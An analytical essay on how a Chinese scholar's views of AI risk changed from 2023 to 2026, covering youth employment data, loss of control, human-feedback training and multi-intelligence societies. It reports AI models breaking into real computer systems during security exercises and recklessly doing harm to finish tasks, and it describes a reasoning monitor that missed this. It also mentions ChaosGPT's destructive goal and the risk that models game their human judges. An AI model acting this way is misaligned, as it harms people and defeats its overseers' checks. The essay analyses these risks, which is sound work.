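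By June, Zhu was asking whether people would eventually become the tools of large models. He said AI might escape control completely, or even wipe out humanity. He wrote that if AI was another Pandora's box, very likely nobody could close it again.

### What happened between March and June

In his June essay, Zhu recounts recent warnings about AI. On March 29, Elon Musk and more than a thousand other technology leaders called for a pause in AI development, which they described as a dangerous race toward unpredictable models. In April, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind large models, gave notice at Google so he could speak freely about the risks. Hinton feared that humanity was only a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. He thought stopping AI development might be rational but would not happen.

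The third event was ChaosGPT. Somebody took AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model work through a task by itself, and told it to destroy humanity. According to the news item Zhu cites, it looked up nuclear weapons and enlisted other AI programs to help.

ChaosGPT is weak evidence of danger from AI itself, since a person chose its goal and the program got no further than searching. Hinton's warning is stronger evidence. Zhu was struck by how quickly Hinton had changed his view, because little more than a month earlier Hinton had called GPT-4 humanity's butterfly, which Zhu took as high praise. But a caterpillar stops being a caterpillar when it becomes a butterfly, so Hinton may already have had doubts when he made the comparison.

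Zhu's March and June statements differ largely in time horizon. In March he said that talk of a threat was premature "for now", and he foresaw a "historical stage" in which humans and AI would coexist and help each other. In June he wrote "sooner or later", which is consistent with his earlier view because a stage can end. The audiences also differed, since the March interview was for general readers who wondered whether ChatGPT would take their jobs, and the June essay was for an academic journal. In May, after Hinton had given notice of his resignation, Zhu was still telling a technology conference how industry would use AI.

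Time and audience don't explain everything, however. Zhu seems to have changed his mind on two points, though he doesn't say so. In March he expected progress to remove many of the problems it causes, but a box that nobody can close is a different kind of problem. He had also called the discussion of threats premature, but three months later he took part in it at length.

### The end of the monopoly on knowledge

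Before he turns to these dangers in the June essay, Zhu describes how people are losing their monopoly on producing knowledge, a change that could help or harm them. He argues that large models can generate new knowledge, alone or with people, whereas libraries and search engines supply knowledge that people have produced. He lists six levels of handling knowledge (remembering, understanding, applying, analyzing, evaluating and creating) and says that large models can contribute at all of them. At this point in the essay, AI still assists the human brain, and the two kinds of intelligence exist side by side.

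Humanity's place depends most on whether people can evaluate what AI produces. If they can, they still decide what to believe, even though they are no longer the only producers of knowledge. Zhu warns that models "hallucinate", or state falsehoods fluently, which could mislead people making decisions. If models produce knowledge faster than people can check it, people must either take it on trust or ask another model to check it.

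People may also lose some pride. Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun, philosophers at Xiamen University, think that losing humanity's position as the only intelligent being could be as great a shock as Darwin's theory of evolution (*从单智慧体社会到多智慧体社会*, "From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society", 2023).

Zheng Yongnian (2025), of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, expects AI to do worse harm than hurting people's pride. In *人工智能时代的社会秩序* ("Social Order in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"), he describes "artificial ignorance" (人工智残), the damage people do to their own intelligence by misusing AI tools. Zhu predicted the opposite, that AI would force people to think harder. Both effects are possible, but competition forces people to improve only if they can't leave the thinking to AI. Asking a chatbot for objections to an essay gives a student more to think about, while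 asking it to write the essay leaves less.

### The jobs forecast

In March 2023 Zhu said that AI should not cause mass unemployment within two or three years. That period ended in March 2026, and he was right about the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread loss of jobs in American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. Employment in their sample had risen by about 6 percent since November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. These figures probably overstate growth, because the sample includes only firms that survived the whole period.

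Young workers did worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall had reached 15 percent by July 2025, within Zhu's period. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Zhu's forecast about *mass* unemployment could therefore come true even if AI made it harder to start a career.

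Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they take education into account, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. But it remains when they leave out technology firms, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

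Zhu also expected people to leave simpler creative work to AI and move up to higher kinds of creative work. The payroll figures partly fit this. Where AI mainly helped workers rather than doing their tasks for them, employment held steady or rose, especially among experienced people. But experienced people learned their trade partly by doing the simpler work, and if employers give that work to AI, fewer beginners will get the practice they need to move up.

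The figures also bear on Zhu's claim in June that AI easily grasps tacit knowledge, the kind people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report in a summary of their paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that young people lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on tacit knowledge. This suggests that tacit knowledge is still harder for AI to replace than textbook knowledge.

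### Humans as tools

Zhu considered job losses less serious than the danger that people would become 工具人, "tool people", a slang term for people whom others use for their own ends. He did not explain how this would happen, but a tool serves somebody's purpose, so the term seems to imply that models would have purposes of their own. He came closer to that idea in his 2024 essay, where he predicted that AI would develop its own psychology. He added that nobody could yet foresee whether AI's emotions would one day dominate the world.

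People could also become tools of a system that has no purposes of its own. In *AI时代的数智治理* ("Digital-Intelligent Governance in the AI Era"), Chen Yun (2025) recalls that early industrialization turned people into appendages of machines. Those machines served the mill owners' purposes. Zheng describes a modern version, a "shepherding society" in which a few people hold and control the technology, its users are scattered, and AI gradually takes the role of the sheepdog. Zhu gives a similar warning that some people may join forces with AI against others. This is the more plausible of the two dangers because it doesn't depend on AI acquiring a will.

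### Loss of control

Zhu also feared that an AI able to reason might cross a line without anyone knowing why, and then harm people. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that partly fit this description. During security exercises, its Claude models broke into real computer systems. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to explain away signs that the systems were real, and that they were reckless, willing to do harm to finish a task. It found no single cause for the biased reasoning in the worst case.

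The models' motives were much narrower than the ones Zhu feared. Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise, no attempt to hide anything and no coordination with other AI systems. One model stopped when it realized its target was real. Unlike ChaosGPT, which had a murderous goal but little ability, these models were very capable and had an ordinary goal. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about extinction, but they show that a system can do real damage without turning against anyone.

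Anthropic was judging its own products, and its first assessment was milder. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because it took the models' statements about a simulation at face value. It has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's own search of about 481 million records of model activity found no other case as severe.

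### What Zhu's remedies would achieve

In March, Xia and Xie asked Zhu about academic cheating and the misuse of AI. He said that law and regulation should keep pace with the technology, and that further progress would solve many of the problems, some of which would simply disappear.

Law works best when a court can hold someone responsible, as with fraud. It does less to stop a race between countries, because a country that slows down alone may fall behind. In the same interview, Zhu advised China to speed up. *Superintelligence development*, a commentary in the Macau Post Daily, proposes an international institution to coordinate AI governance and keep the contest from becoming an arms race. Zhu does not propose one, though he reports Hinton's wish for cooperation. He also predicted in June that any attempt to compete with open-source models would fail. Developers can't recall a model that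 anyone can download, so AI would be harder to regulate if open models prevailed.

His trust in progress has some support. In a simulation Anthropic built to resemble its worst incident, the model from that incident took severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. But people can learn from a failure only if they survive it and remain in charge.

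The journalist Peng Fei put an argument much like Zhu's to Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Peng said that better technology and governance had eventually let people enjoy the benefits of past technological revolutions and avoid the harm. Zeng answered in *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence") that superintelligence is unlike any earlier tool, because it may think for itself. A slight mismatch between its goals and human values could then grow into a catastrophe. The record of earlier technologies is therefore a poor guarantee of safety, though this doesn't make a catastrophe likely.

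In June Zhu added a technical remedy from cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures how warm the room has become and adjusts the heating. For a large model, the feedback comes from people who rate its answers. Engineers train a second model to predict those ratings, then train the first to produce answers that the second scores highly. Zhu wanted designers to build such feedback into their models, and in 2026 he called it a key technology for making language models follow human intentions.

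The method depends on how well people can judge the answers. They reward answers that look good to them, so a model more capable than its judges could learn to give answers that only seem good. Automated judges have a similar weakness. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' written reasoning for signs of recklessness, and found that it would have missed the worst incident. The model had reasoned that the systems were simulated, and the monitor accepted that reasoning.

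Hinton has since suggested giving AI maternal instincts, rather than relying on obedience, so that it would care about people even after surpassing them, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported in *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"*. Nobody has yet shown how to do that.

Zhu's boldest idea is to leave "seeds" of humanity. He wrote in June that people's choices were shrinking but that they must not give up on restoring human values. He added that migration to Mars at least showed this kind of foresight. He seems to be praising an attitude more than proposing a plan, and by seeds he may mean values as much as people. A colony that could support itself might outlive a nuclear war or a pandemic on Earth. It would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence, which could send signals or spacecraft to Mars, where the colonists would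 depend on computers for air and water.

### A society of several intelligences

Wang and Ma develop the idea of coexistence more fully than Zhu does. They contrast two kinds of society. The first is zero-sum: only one kind of advanced intelligence can exist, and each newcomer destroys and replaces the last. In the second, several kinds live together and all can gain. They imagine nine kinds of new agent, including enhanced humans, robots, swarms of machines and beings that exist only in virtual worlds.

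Wang and Ma admit that people would have no advantage over a superintelligence in a zero-sum contest. They want stricter laws, ethics boards and compassionate AI. They would also drop the principle that AI may only obey humans, and recognize some AI systems as moral agents. They argue that people have this status because they declared it for themselves, and that a self-aware AI could do the same.

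Wang and Ma take that argument from Searle but leave out his requirement that a group accept the declaration. For example, a banknote isn't money if only its printer accepts it. An AI system could declare its standing, but people would still have to agree.

The case for harmony has a larger gap. A game in which everyone *can* gain doesn't give each player a reason to cooperate. Suppose a superintelligence could gain 100 units by pushing people aside or 90 by cooperating, and that cooperation would bring people 20. Cooperation produces the larger total, 110 against 100, but the superintelligence does better without it. Wang and Ma don't show why it would cooperate anyway. Compassion could be the reason, so their harmonious society depends on the same unsolved problem as Hinton's idea of maternal instincts.

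The friendly competition that Zhu described in March has a similar weakness. It is easiest to imagine while people and AI can each do things the other can't. If AI becomes better at nearly everything, people will have less to offer it, and whether the competition stays friendly will depend on AI's values or on human control.

### Humility and accelerationism

In the 2026 essay, Zhu expects the singularity within about twenty years, but he doesn't mention human tools, extinction or Mars. He compared AI to Pandora's box in 2023, and now compares Turing's 1936 paper to the fire of Prometheus. He still calls for humility and awe before the unknown. His two examples are the limit Turing proved with the halting problem and the Dartmouth participants, who were optimistic but never claimed they could build a perfect intelligent machine at once.

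Turing's proof is a better example of humility than the Dartmouth proposal. In a passage Zhu quotes, the Dartmouth organizers suggested that a carefully chosen group could make significant progress in a single summer. But even the humility in Turing's proof is different from the kind a safety problem requires, because a machine that can't solve every mathematical problem could still be far too capable for people to control.

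Zhu concludes that only persistent and endless scientific exploration can cope with a world increasingly dominated by technological accelerationism. He doesn't define the term, which usually means the belief that technology should advance as fast as possible. Chen contrasts one form of it, "effective accelerationism", with "superalignment", the effort to keep very powerful AI in line with human values. Zhu takes neither side. Scientific exploration also advances AI, so it can restrain accelerationism only if researchers direct more of it toward understanding and controlling existing systems. Zhu doesn't ask for that, and he doesn't say whether humility would lead a laboratory to release its models more slowly.
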